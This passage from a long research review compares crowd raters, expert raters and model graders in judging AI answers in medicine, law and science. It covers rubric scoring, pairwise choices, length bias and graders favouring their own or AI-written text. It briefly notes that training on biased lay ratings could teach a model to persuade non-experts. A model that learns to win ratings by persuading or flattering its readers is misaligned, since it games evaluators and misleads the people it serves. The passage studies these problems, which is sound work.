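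The hard pairs seem to have been hard for everyone. When three of the researchers judged 30 of them, their alpha was only 0.03, so experts would not have settled those cases either. Scoring answers one at a time was much less reliable than comparing them, with an alpha of 0.21 even after the same filtering.

Gienapp and colleagues asked crowd raters which answer was easier to follow, covered more of the topic or had a more consistent style. They left out factual correctness because judging it requires a close comparison of the answer with its sources. Their results therefore support using crowds for the qualities that non-experts can judge, but they did not test whether crowds can catch errors.

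There is some evidence that crowds can judge facts when they can look them up. According to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on misinformation, non-experts' verdicts on the truthfulness of public statements often matched those of professional fact-checkers, and combining several people's verdicts improved them. The raters searched for evidence and consulted multiple sources. Searching probably works less well for a specialist question, where the rater may not understand the sources or know what to search for. For example, someone who looks up diet and cancer will find sound general advice to eat less fat, and may not realise that pancreatic cancer is an exception.

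Crowds can also represent the people who will use an answer. A dietitian who has explained enzymes for twenty years may no longer notice which sentence would confuse a new patient. In one of Kumar and colleagues' sets of conversations, the people seeking support rated how understood or accepted the replies made them feel. The crowd's ratings were closer to the support-seekers' than the experts' were on six of nine qualities, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The crowd may therefore be the better judge if the aim is for people to feel understood, although Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd and the support-seekers both gave generous ratings out of politeness.

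Crowd raters represent users only if researchers recruit people who resemble those users. Chi and colleagues' raters were American adults reading about other people's distress, and someone in the middle of a family quarrel might have judged the same replies differently.

### Why more raters don't remove a shared error

How much extra raters help depends on how much of their error is shared. Suppose every rater's score is off by a shared amount b, plus a random error of their own with a standard deviation of s. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the average of k raters is then

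√(b² + s²/k)

Adding raters shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. The table shows the effect on a ten-point scale if b is 1 point and s is 2 points.

| Raters | Random error left in the average | Total typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.02 |

The first few raters remove most of the removable error. Going from 25 raters to 100 quadruples the cost but improves the average by only 0.06 points.

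Adding raters can make the result of a majority vote worse. Suppose 60% of people wrongly believe that patients with pancreatic cancer should avoid fat. One randomly chosen rater will approve that advice 60% of the time. A majority of 11 raters will approve it 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 will approve it 98% of the time.

A shared error that raises every score equally leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. A shared error does harm when it favours some answers over others, as it would if laypeople consistently overlooked endorsement in friend-style replies. Training on such ratings could teach a model to persuade non-experts instead of helping them.

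Three raters per answer are often too few to show whether a crowd's errors are independent or shared. Chi and colleagues' lay majorities found 18 of the 30 endorsements, or 60%. We would expect this if each layperson independently had about a 57% chance of noticing any endorsement, in which case a majority vote of 15 raters per reply would find about 70% of them and one of 101 raters about 91%. But the result could also arise if 18 endorsements were obvious to almost everyone and the other 12 to almost no one. More raters would then find nothing new, and the laypeople would need other help, such as an AI-written critique that points out what to look for.

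## How closely do model graders follow specialists?

When specialists have already written down, point by point, what a good answer contains, model graders agree with specialists about as often as specialists agree with each other. A model that has to supply the expertise itself usually agrees with them less often and tends to overrate polished text. Some results don't fit this pattern, including good ones from the newest models.

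### What a model grader does

A researcher using a model grader sends a model the question, the answer and instructions on what to judge, sometimes with a reference answer or a rubric. The model returns the type of verdict the researcher asked for, such as a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two answers, often with a short reason. If there is a rubric, the model marks each criterion as met or not met, and ordinary software adds up the points.

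A grader with a reference answer can compare answers instead of solving the question itself. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice exam questions into open ones. One question describes a 36-year-old woman with heavy, painful periods, fatigue and a tumour the size of a four-month pregnancy, and asks what blood results and diagnosis to expect. The reference answer is anaemia and uterine myomas (benign growths also called fibroids). Given that answer, a grader only has to recognise that "low haemoglobin and fibroids" means the same thing, rather than make the diagnosis first.

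A grader without an answer key is also likely to repeat its own mistakes. A reader of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, described grading as answering the question oneself and then checking whether the two answers match. If that is right, a model that misdiagnoses a patient will tend to approve the same misdiagnosis in another answer, especially one written by a copy of the same model.

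The answer key prevents this, but any mistakes in the key carry over into the grading. It also focuses the grader on what the key covers, so an answer that gets the diagnosis right but adds a dangerous drug dose may pass.

### Agreement on criteria that experts wrote

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 1,100 tasks in law and finance, each with 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion had to cover one point, contain everything a grader needed to apply it, and be objective enough for most readers to agree on the verdict. A typical negative criterion deducts points for discussing a particular section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question. Other experts then reviewed the criteria and accepted 93.9%.

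On 101 of the tasks, two experts and three models marked which criteria the answers from two AI systems met. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. Agreement with the experts was 0.605 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 0.603 for OpenAI's o4-mini, and 0.535 for Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison is fair because Akyürek and colleagues compared each model with one expert at a time, not with a panel's majority.

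If answers meet about half of the criteria, a kappa of 0.6 corresponds to 80% agreement, so a model and an expert would still differ on about three of the 16 or 17 criteria in a typical rubric. Two experts would differ on about as many.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, also compared its model grader with physicians. It used macro F1, which averages how well a grader identifies the criteria an answer meets and those it doesn't. Akyürek and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.80 for their two better models and 0.81 for their experts, and say both figures are higher than HealthBench's. If people and models both agreed less on HealthBench, its criteria or answers were probably harder to judge, and the model grader was not the main problem.

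### Real clinical questions, without a key

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared how physicians and models judged answers to 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical AI tool. The answers came from OpenEvidence and three general models. A group of 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialty on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness. The three general models then judged the same pairs without a reference or a rubric, and with the names of the systems hidden.

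Physicians ranked OpenEvidence first and GPT-5.5 last on all five qualities. Feng and colleagues report that the model graders generally agreed with the physicians about the best system but ordered the others differently. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, averaged over the five qualities. Four systems form six pairs, or 30 across the five qualities, so each average converts exactly to the number of pairs that the model and the physicians ordered the same way.

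| Grader | Average tau with physicians | Pairs in the same order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| Models combined | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

Random ordering would match about 15 pairs. A grader that ranked OpenEvidence first on every quality would also match 15, even if it got every other pair wrong. GPT-5.5 and the combined panel matched fewer than 15, so each must have ranked another system above OpenEvidence on at least one quality. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, particularly on accuracy and clinical usefulness.

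Tau exaggerates some of the disagreement. Physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equal on accuracy, so a grader that swapped them would get a lower tau over a difference physicians barely saw. This doesn't explain GPT-5.5's ranking, because physicians preferred its answers on accuracy only about 15% of the time against any of the other three models.

The models also put wider margins between systems than the physicians did. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer 25 percentage points more often than its rival's. Some of the difference may come from pooling 149 people whose opinions partly cancel out, while a single model applies the same preference every time. A developer relying on the models' margins would still have thought the systems much further apart than physicians found them.

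Individual physicians did not agree closely with each other either. When two of them rated the same pair of answers, their weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four qualities and 0.09 on ease of verification. The rankings are more reliable than individual ratings because they average over many comparisons, but averaging does not remove preferences that physicians share. For instance, models and physicians agreed most on completeness, where both tended to prefer the longer answer. They could have agreed because both used length to judge completeness as easily as because they shared medical knowledge.

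OpenEvidence itself ran the survey. It emailed 12,000 physicians. About 1% finished, and roughly half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. The account holders might have preferred a familiar style of answer, which would make the model graders look worse for not favoring that style. But OpenEvidence also came first among physicians without an account, by a smaller margin.

### A legal exam where the key didn't help

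Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, and candidates to join it must write a judgment on a fictional case as part of an exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the exam to three AI models and had the official committee mark their judgments. They then gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and asked it to mark the same judgments.

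| Who wrote the judgment | Legal provisions: committee (of 30) | Legal provisions: GPT-4o | Total: committee (of 100) | Total: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

Candidates need 50 points to pass, so the committee failed all three judgments, while GPT-4o would have passed them all. The committee's scores for the best and worst judgments differed by 29 points, and GPT-4o's by only 5. GPT-4o gave GPT-4.1's judgment 51 points more than the committee did, and 50 of those came from two criteria, the use of legal provisions and the analysis of the facts. On style and language, the two graders were only a point apart for the better two judgments.

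The committee had found that the judgments cited irrelevant provisions and an article that doesn't exist. It also admitted that the judgments had looked convincing at first glance, and GPT-4o's marks are roughly what one would expect from a reader who relied on that first impression.

This seems to conflict with the idea that clear criteria bring agreement, since GPT-4o had both criteria and a key. But the criteria named broad qualities, such as whether the judgment used existing, necessary and applicable law, and left the grader to decide how many of the 30 points the judgment deserved. Akyürek and colleagues would have needed a separate criterion for each provision the judgment should cite. The evidence is also limited to three judgments, one committee and a model grader that is now well out of date.

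### Medical exams and closeness to the key

Lasik and colleagues had a newer grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mark answers to open medical questions using an answer key for each question. Medical experts marked the same answers with the same keys. On the 743 answers that remained after exclusions, the model agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.649.

The experts passed 220 of the answers and the model passed 270. At those pass rates, a kappa of 0.649 means they agreed on about 84% of answers and disagreed on about 116. The model passed 50 more answers than the experts did, so it must have passed about 83 that they failed and failed about 33 that they passed. Those 83 are nearly a third of the answers the model passed.

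The experts agreed with each other at 0.921, but comparing the model with that figure makes it look worse than it should. The researchers calculated the figure from only 15 control questions, after removing one of the six experts for disagreeing with the others on those questions.

A senior physician then examined 74 cases in which one expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven model graders, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In three cases, the official key was inconsistent with current medical knowledge. The physician sorted the other 71 by features that could explain the disagreement. The table lists the most common features, and an answer could have more than one.

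| Feature of the answer | Cases | Expert passed, models failed | Expert failed, models passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reading of the question that the key didn't anticipate | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Error in unnecessary extra content | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Medical term that doesn't exist | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Less detail than the key | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Misspelt medical term | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The model graders passed answers that contained the expected words, even if another sentence had a serious error, and they failed reasonable answers that the key hadn't anticipated. Most of the unexpected readings of the questions arose because the researchers had removed the multiple-choice options. Three questions had originally asked which of several statements was false. Without the list, the AI systems taking the exam made up their own false statements, which fairly answered the question but matched nothing in the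 key.

An author with ownership bias would also make the second kind of mistake, but a model grader can make it with an answer it didn't help write. The researchers may have overestimated how common this mistake is, because the expert they removed as an outlier had graded 13 of the 20 answers with unexpected readings. The remaining experts graded the other seven and passed them all.

### A preference for AI-written text

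Research proposals have no answer key, and their style can easily affect their grades. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) uses one-page plans for eight research projects. A researcher wrote one plan for each project, and three AI models from mid-2025 wrote one each. Four senior physicists and two newer models scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

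| Reviewer | Human-written plans | AI-written plans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four physicists | 3.52 | 3.51 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 | 0.88 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 | 0.94 |

People and models gave the human-written plans almost the same scores, but models scored the AI-written plans higher than people did. That gap was widest on clarity, where the models gave AI-written plans close to full marks, and narrowest on whether the methods suited the scientific goal.

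The comparison resembles the test for ownership bias described earlier, with AI-written plans in place of answers that resemble the author's. It has the same weakness, because nobody knows how good the plans were. The physicists had to guess whether each plan was human or AI before scoring it, and they guessed right for 79% of AI-written plans and 72% of human-written ones. If some of them disliked plans that looked AI-written, part of the gap is their bias. The study does establish that replacing the physicists with models would have given AI-written plans an advantage of nearly a point.

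Both models gave their highest average score to plans by ChatGPT, which the physicists had rated lowest, and didn't favour their own maker's products. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models rate AI-style writing higher in general. The same gap appeared in a separate run in which a model scored every plan before considering who wrote it, so labelling a plan as AI-written probably wasn't what raised its score.

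An earlier paper, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, did find that models prefer their own text. When GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 judged summaries of news articles, all three favoured their own, most strongly over human-written ones. To find out why, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own writing. The better a model became at recognising it, the more it preferred it. This correlation remained when the models were trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels.

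According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), later work traced the preference to how familiar the text is to the model, and not only to whether the same family of models wrote it. This fits the proposal study, because AI models write in similar ways, so their text would be familiar to each other. It is a weaker explanation for GPT-5.5's high marks for its own medical answers, since the other answers it was shown were also written by AI. The forum reader's explanation, that a model repeats its own mistakes, may be better there. If GPT-5.5 got a fact about a drug wrong when it answered, it would make the same mistake when it graded.

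Preferences that models share also limit what a panel of models can do. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared verdicts on replies to hateful posts. One model, OLMo 2 32B, agreed with other models at an average kappa of 0.390 when choosing between replies, but with experts at only 0.107. Adding models to such a panel mostly adds similar verdicts, which may be why the combined panel did so badly on the clinical questions. But *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families followed human raters better than one large model did.

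### Finding errors in proofs

A model can be good at solving problems but poor at grading solutions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Google's Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate when it graded Olympiad proofs.

Barkallah and colleagues built a harder test, FirstProofGradingBench, from the solutions and referee reports in First Proof's second batch. A grader receives the problem and the proof, with no reference solution, and must list the errors. When they asked GPT-5.5 to do this directly, it found 54% of the errors referees had reported. The referees had also reported about three-quarters of the errors it listed.

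They then had a model rewrite the proof as a series of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. GPT-5.5 checked one module at a time, taking the results of earlier modules as given. This helps catch steps that overstate an earlier result, because the exact statement of that result appears next to the step. The method found 66% of the errors in a single run and 71% after repeated runs, with about the same share of false alarms, whereas repeating the direct method barely helped.

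The benchmark has only 24 errors, so the improvement from 54% to 66% is about three errors. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and decided which of the graders' findings matched it. This could favour objections phrased the way GPT-5.5 would phrase them.

More importantly, the benchmark contains only proofs on which the referees agreed. The researchers dropped one system's solutions because they had so many errors, then kept 13 proofs that every referee considered seriously flawed and three that all considered essentially flawless. They left out the proofs that needed minor revisions, where a grader has to judge whether a gap matters. A model could therefore do well on this benchmark and still be poor at the decisions referees find hardest. With only three correct proofs, the benchmark also provides little evidence of how often a model would reject good work.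 *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which covers the judging of text about computer code, uses a better design. It groups items by how much the human raters agreed and compares models with people separately in each group.

### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

So far, models have done best with detailed criteria and worst with none. The Polish exams show that a key helps only with what it covers. The difference between near-experts and question authors in Hwang and colleagues' study weakly supports this. But in three studies from 2026, models judged research without a key, and two found that the model did at least as well as another expert.

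In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas on six qualities, including novelty and importance. GPT-6 Astra, a model from autumn 2026, correlated with the experts at 0.59, and the experts correlated with each other at 0.57. Stronger models followed the experts more closely, and the lowest correlation was 0.43, for the small Qwen3.8-27B. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and 50 people with graduate training choose between AI-written research reports. The model agreed with individual people 68% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 58% of the time. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on AI agents that plan experiments, two experts agreed with each other more than with the model. Their scores correlated at 0.73, while the model's correlated with theirs at only 0.41 and 0.54.

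| What the graders judged | Measure | Model with expert | Expert with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and financial answers, Akyürek and colleagues | Kappa | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Open medical answers, Lasik and colleagues | Kappa | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Research ideas, *InsightPro* | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Experiment plans, *Beyond Accuracy* | Correlation | 0.41, 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Research reports, Artiles and colleagues | Percentage agreement | 68% | 58% |

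The rows use different measures, so figures can be compared safely only within a row. Still, the experts' agreement with each other seems to vary at least as much as the models' agreement with experts. Whether a model "matches the experts" therefore depends heavily on how much the experts agree, and they don't agree much about research ideas. A grader that perfectly followed the experts' shared opinion would have correlated with each expert in *InsightPro* at about 0.75, the square root of 0.57, so GPT-6 Astra had room to improve.

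GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve on the research reports, where it agreed with people 68% of the time. People agreed with each other 58% of the time, which means that each is right about 70% of the time if their errors are independent. A perfect grader would agree with them equally often. But there were only ten pairs of reports, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's 68% runs from 54% to 80%.

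These results weaken the rule that a model needs experts to specify the answer first. Judging novelty and importance takes expertise, and GPT-6 Astra judged both about as an expert would. It agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other only on soundness, where a knowledgeable reader is most likely to notice that an idea won't work. None of these studies tested the rule directly by having the same model grade the same answers with and without the experts' criteria.

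Newer AI systems also make fewer errors, which makes a poor grader harder to spot. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) checked a model grader on 105 answers from autumn 2026 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The grader agreed with the researchers on whether an answer contained a faithful description in 102 cases, or 97%. But it had called every answer faithful, including the three that weren't, so its kappa was zero.

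## Do checklists or overall judgments capture expert opinion better?

Neither method consistently captures expert opinion better. With a checklist, graders look for particular points, but an answer that an expert would reject can still score highly. With an overall judgment, the expert decides what matters most, but can be swayed by length and polish. In the most direct comparison, lawyers recovered the intended order of quality much better by choosing between answers than by scoring them against rubrics. However, about two-thirds of their choices' advantage over guessing was linked to answer length.

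### From criteria and choices to scores

A rubric score is a weighted sum. If criterion i carries wᵢ points, and xᵢ is 1 when the answer meets the criterion and 0 when it doesn't, then

score = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ⁺ wᵢ

The numerator is the sum of the points for every criterion, including negative points for faults. The denominator is the sum of only the positive points, so a perfect answer scores 1.

Suppose the owner of a small company has just received formal notice of a lawsuit in a US federal court and asks an AI system what to do. The company normally has 21 days to respond. Answer A is thorough but gives the deadline as 60 days, which applies only to defendants who have agreed to waive formal notice. Answer B is short and gets the deadline right.

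| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct deadline | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Warns that missing it can lose the case by default | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Explains that a company needs a lawyer in federal court | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tells the owner to preserve documents | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tells the owner to notify the insurer | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Explains how to ask the court to dismiss the case | 4 | 4 | 0 |
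| Total | 20 | 16 | 10 |

Answer A scores 80% on a checklist and answer B scores 50%. Most lawyers would still choose B, because a client who relied on A could lose the case before filing anything.

The rubric's writer could solve this with a gate, a rule that sets the whole score to zero if the answer contains a disqualifying error, but the writer has to foresee the error. If answer A had given the right deadline and then advised the owner to move the company's money to a relative, it would have scored full marks under this rubric.

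A lawyer making an overall judgment can penalise an error that nobody foresaw, but only after noticing it. Sixty days is a real deadline in the same set of rules, so a lawyer who skims both answers could miss the mistake and prefer A for its thoroughness. The checklist is better for finding this error because it makes the grader look at the number, but an overall judgment is better for deciding how much the error should count.

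How much a wrong result should count also depends on the purpose of the grade. In the German legal benchmark *BenGER*, a correct result is only one of ten qualities graded, and 50 points out of 100 are enough to pass, so a well-reasoned solution can pass with the wrong result. That suits an exam in legal reasoning better than advice to a client. In Japan's bar exam, a score below 25% means instant failure. The law faculty who graded AI answers for *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) judged each answer as a whole, so they could score an unacceptable answer below 25% without needing a criterion for its specific error.

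Pairwise choices need a different formula. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, gives each answer a strength θ and assumes that the probability of an expert choosing answer i over answer j is

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

Software finds the strengths that best fit the choices and ranks the answers by them. If 15 out of 20 lawyers choose B over A, the odds are 3 to 1, and B's strength is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than A's. If answer C beats B by 2 to 1, the model predicts that C will beat A by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared C with A. Adding the same number to every strength leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the strengths show which answer is better but not whether any answer is good enough to give a client.

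### JudgmentBench

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues released JudgmentBench to compare the two methods on the same legal work. Its 30 tasks came from Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, and included drafting objections to a subpoena and summarising a credit agreement. Legal experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other legal experts reviewed it.

To get answers of different quality, the researchers told one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. The answers were graded by 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer at each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task and produced 1,539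 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

| | Choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual comparisons that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlations make the difference look larger than it is for a single lawyer. About 17 lawyers judged each task by each method. If each lawyer independently picks the better answer 67% of the time, a majority of 17 will pick it 93% of the time. At 54%, a majority will pick it 64% of the time. Pooling therefore widens the gap from 13 percentage points to 29.

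The two correlations also summarise different data, because the researchers ranked the three levels by Bradley–Terry strength for the choices and by average score for the rubrics. With only three levels to rank, swapping two neighbours lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5. The share of level pairs that the pooled judgments put in the intended order is easier to interpret, and the difference is still large, at 91% for choices and 57% for rubrics.

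More lawyers would not necessarily have made the rubrics better at separating the levels. Yang and colleagues point out that average rubric scores converge on whatever earns points under the rubric, which may not be what the researchers varied. When they compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, both answers got the same points about three-quarters of the time. The better answer got more points in 13% to 14% of cases and fewer in about 11%. Most criteria therefore did little to separate the levels, either because both answers met them or because neither did.

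The rubrics may have missed much of what the instructions changed. The researchers examined five rubrics and found that 80% of the criteria matched one of the six qualities they had varied, but mostly completeness. A rubric with little about nuance or judgment would miss differences in those qualities. A better rubric might have done much better, so JudgmentBench can't show how well rubrics work in general.

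Deductions caused a further problem when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics. Between the intermediate and excellent answers, its average positive points rose from 9.4 to 10.3, but its deductions rose from 1.9 to 3.0, so the excellent answers scored slightly lower overall. Longer answers probably gave it more to penalise. Ignoring the deductions greatly improved GPT-5.4's ordering of the answers but made little difference to the lawyers'.

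### How much of the result was length?

The higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of JudgmentBench's comparisons. A grader who always picked the longer answer would have scored nearly perfectly, far above the lawyers' 67%.

To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 earlier comparisons. The "excellent" answer stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker answer, which had been shorter, to be longer by about the same number of words. The lawyers then chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

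The researchers used a simple model to separate length from everything else. If L is the advantage from being longer and Q is the advantage from other differences, then

before = 50% + Q + L
after = 50% + Q − L

Solving these gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over guessing. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 57% for the share due to other differences. Under this model, lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time if both answers were equally long, slightly above the rubrics' 54%. The rubrics' figure might also fall with equal lengths, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, but the follow-up tested only choices.

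Graders can have good reason to prefer longer answers. A longer legal memo may cover an exception that the shorter one leaves out, and the rewritten answers may have become better as well as longer. But length also makes the model graders' results hard to interpret. All eight models tested matched the intended order more often with choices than with rubrics, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 89% with choices. That could reflect better legal judgment than the lawyers had, or a stronger tendency to pick long answers.

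In saving time, the lawyers may also have missed important details. In a typical pair, the answers differed by about 600 words and the longer one was usually 1.4 to 2 times as long, so together they ran to roughly 1,800 words or more. Reading both takes about seven minutes, but the median choice took less than two. Each answer appeared in two comparisons, so later choices needed less reading, but many lawyers probably still skimmed. A lawyer who skims can see which answer is longer and better organised, but could easily miss the difference between 21 days and 60.

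### Can experts recognise quality they cannot list?

Researchers in education have argued that experienced markers recognise features of good work that they find hard to name in advance, and that the quality of complex work does not divide neatly into parts. Yang and colleagues trace this argument through D. Royce Sadler's 2009 paper on preset criteria and Alastair Pollitt's 2012 paper on comparative judgment. A legal brief could make every point on a list and still fail to persuade because it made them in the wrong order. Adding a criterion for "persuasive structure" would still leave the grader to make an overall judgment.

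Thurstone's older argument for comparisons is that comparing is easier than scoring. This argument does not depend on hidden expertise, so if it is right, a novice should benefit as much as an expert. Yang and colleagues cite research on second-language writing in which novice and experienced raters were about equally reliable when they made comparisons.

JudgmentBench fits Thurstone's explanation better. If lawyers' choices drew on knowledge that takes decades to acquire, the most experienced lawyers should have gained most from choosing freely. But those with at least 20 years' experience matched the intended order in only 56% of their choices, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years. Their choices beat their rubric scores by five points, compared with 19 points for the less experienced group. The most experienced group had only seven lawyers, so chance could explain some of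 the difference. Those lawyers may also have preferred shorter documents, which the study would have counted as a mistake almost every time.

### When checklists follow experts better

A study by Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal databases, seems to favour checklists. The study, *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025), tested a method called DeCE on 224 legal questions. Attorneys had written each question and a reference answer that separated required information from merely helpful information. A model turned the required information into criteria and measured an AI answer's recall, the share of those criteria it met. The model also split the answer into claims and measured its precision, the share of those claims that the reference supported.

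In one example, about medical malpractice suits in Minnesota, the answer met three of four criteria and the reference supported four of its six claims. Its recall, R, was therefore 0.75 and its precision, P, 0.67. The researchers combined the two with a formula that gives recall more weight:

F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R)

This comes to 0.73. They gave precision less weight because a reference answer rarely lists every valid legal authority, so a model loses precision when it cites a good case the attorney left out.

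DeCE's scores correlated at 0.78 with the legal experts' scores. When the same model gave each answer a single score from 0 to 4, the correlation was only 0.35. But in this comparison the experts, like DeCE, had graded by precision and recall. Yu and colleagues' appendix includes the results for experts who gave a single overall score.

| Model's method | Correlation with experts' precision-and-recall scores | Correlation with experts' overall scores |
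|---|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Single overall score | 0.35 | 0.59 |

Each method better predicted the grades of experts who had used that same method. The columns cover different sets of answers, so only comparisons within a column are safe. Only one expert graded each answer, so we don't know how closely a second lawyer would have agreed with the first. The headline result shows that a model can apply a checklist much as a lawyer would, but not that the checklist captures the lawyer's overall opinion of the answer.

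*Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) is a harder test for checklists because it compares their results with experts' overall choices. For each of 136 pairs, experts chose the better of two pieces of feedback on a student's essay. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts' consensus on 107 pairs (79%) when it chose directly, and on 125 (92%) when it used detailed criteria based on the essay. The researchers also matched the pairs for length, which removed the cue that probably helped choices in JudgmentBench. This is good evidence that a checklist can help a model predict an overall judgment, though judging feedback on an essay takes less specialist knowledge than judging a legal memo.

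But splitting a judgment into parts doesn't always help. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of setting up a model grader on expert-graded material, including persuasive essays, biology tasks and attempts to get harmful answers out of AI models. The simplest method, which used a single rubric, did best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with basic model graders. Breaking the judgment into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler approaches. Checking a list of items showed no consistent advantage, although it might help small models or tasks with long lists of criteria.

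These two studies may disagree because they used different types of criteria. A criterion written for a particular essay gives the grader new information about what that essay needs. Splitting a general standard such as "argues persuasively" into smaller general standards adds little information, and someone still has to decide how to combine them.

### Detail helps with some qualities and not others

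*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians agree more when they rate whole answers or single sentences. The study used 100 questions from real patients, each with answers from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time, with three physicians rating each answer. The table shows their agreement on a three-point scale, measured with Randolph's kappa, which also corrects for chance agreement.

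| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

A physician can often check whether a sentence is true without looking at the rest of the answer. Relevance is harder to judge this way because a sentence that seems beside the point may prepare for the next one. Risks are hardest because the physician has to think of a warning that no sentence contains, such as the one about warfarin in the ibuprofen example. Even the improvement on risks in the table is doubtful, since it nearly disappeared when the researchers reduced the sentence ratings to one yes-or-no verdict per answer.

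The gain on correctness may also be smaller than it looks. Randolph's kappa is calculated as if chance would spread ratings evenly over the three categories, so it is high whenever nearly everything gets the same rating. Two physicians who each marked a random 97% of sentences as correct would reach a kappa of about 0.91. Average correctness was between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1, depending on who had written the answers, so the high agreement may mainly reflect how rare false sentences were.

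Rating by sentence did change how the physicians' answers compared with the AI answers. The physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when rated as a whole, against 0.92 and 0.93 for the two models, but 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of the whole answers marked the physicians down for being brief, much as JudgmentBench's lawyers may have done. But a short answer can be true in every sentence and still mislead overall, in which case the lower score was fair.

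Sentence ratings took almost twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer instead of 239. The researchers suggest saving time by rating only three sentences per answer, which gave results close to those from rating six. Rating three is reasonable for comparing AI systems over many answers, but risky for approving a single answer. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer contains a dangerous error, a random sample of three will miss it five times out of eight.

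### Can models check the items?

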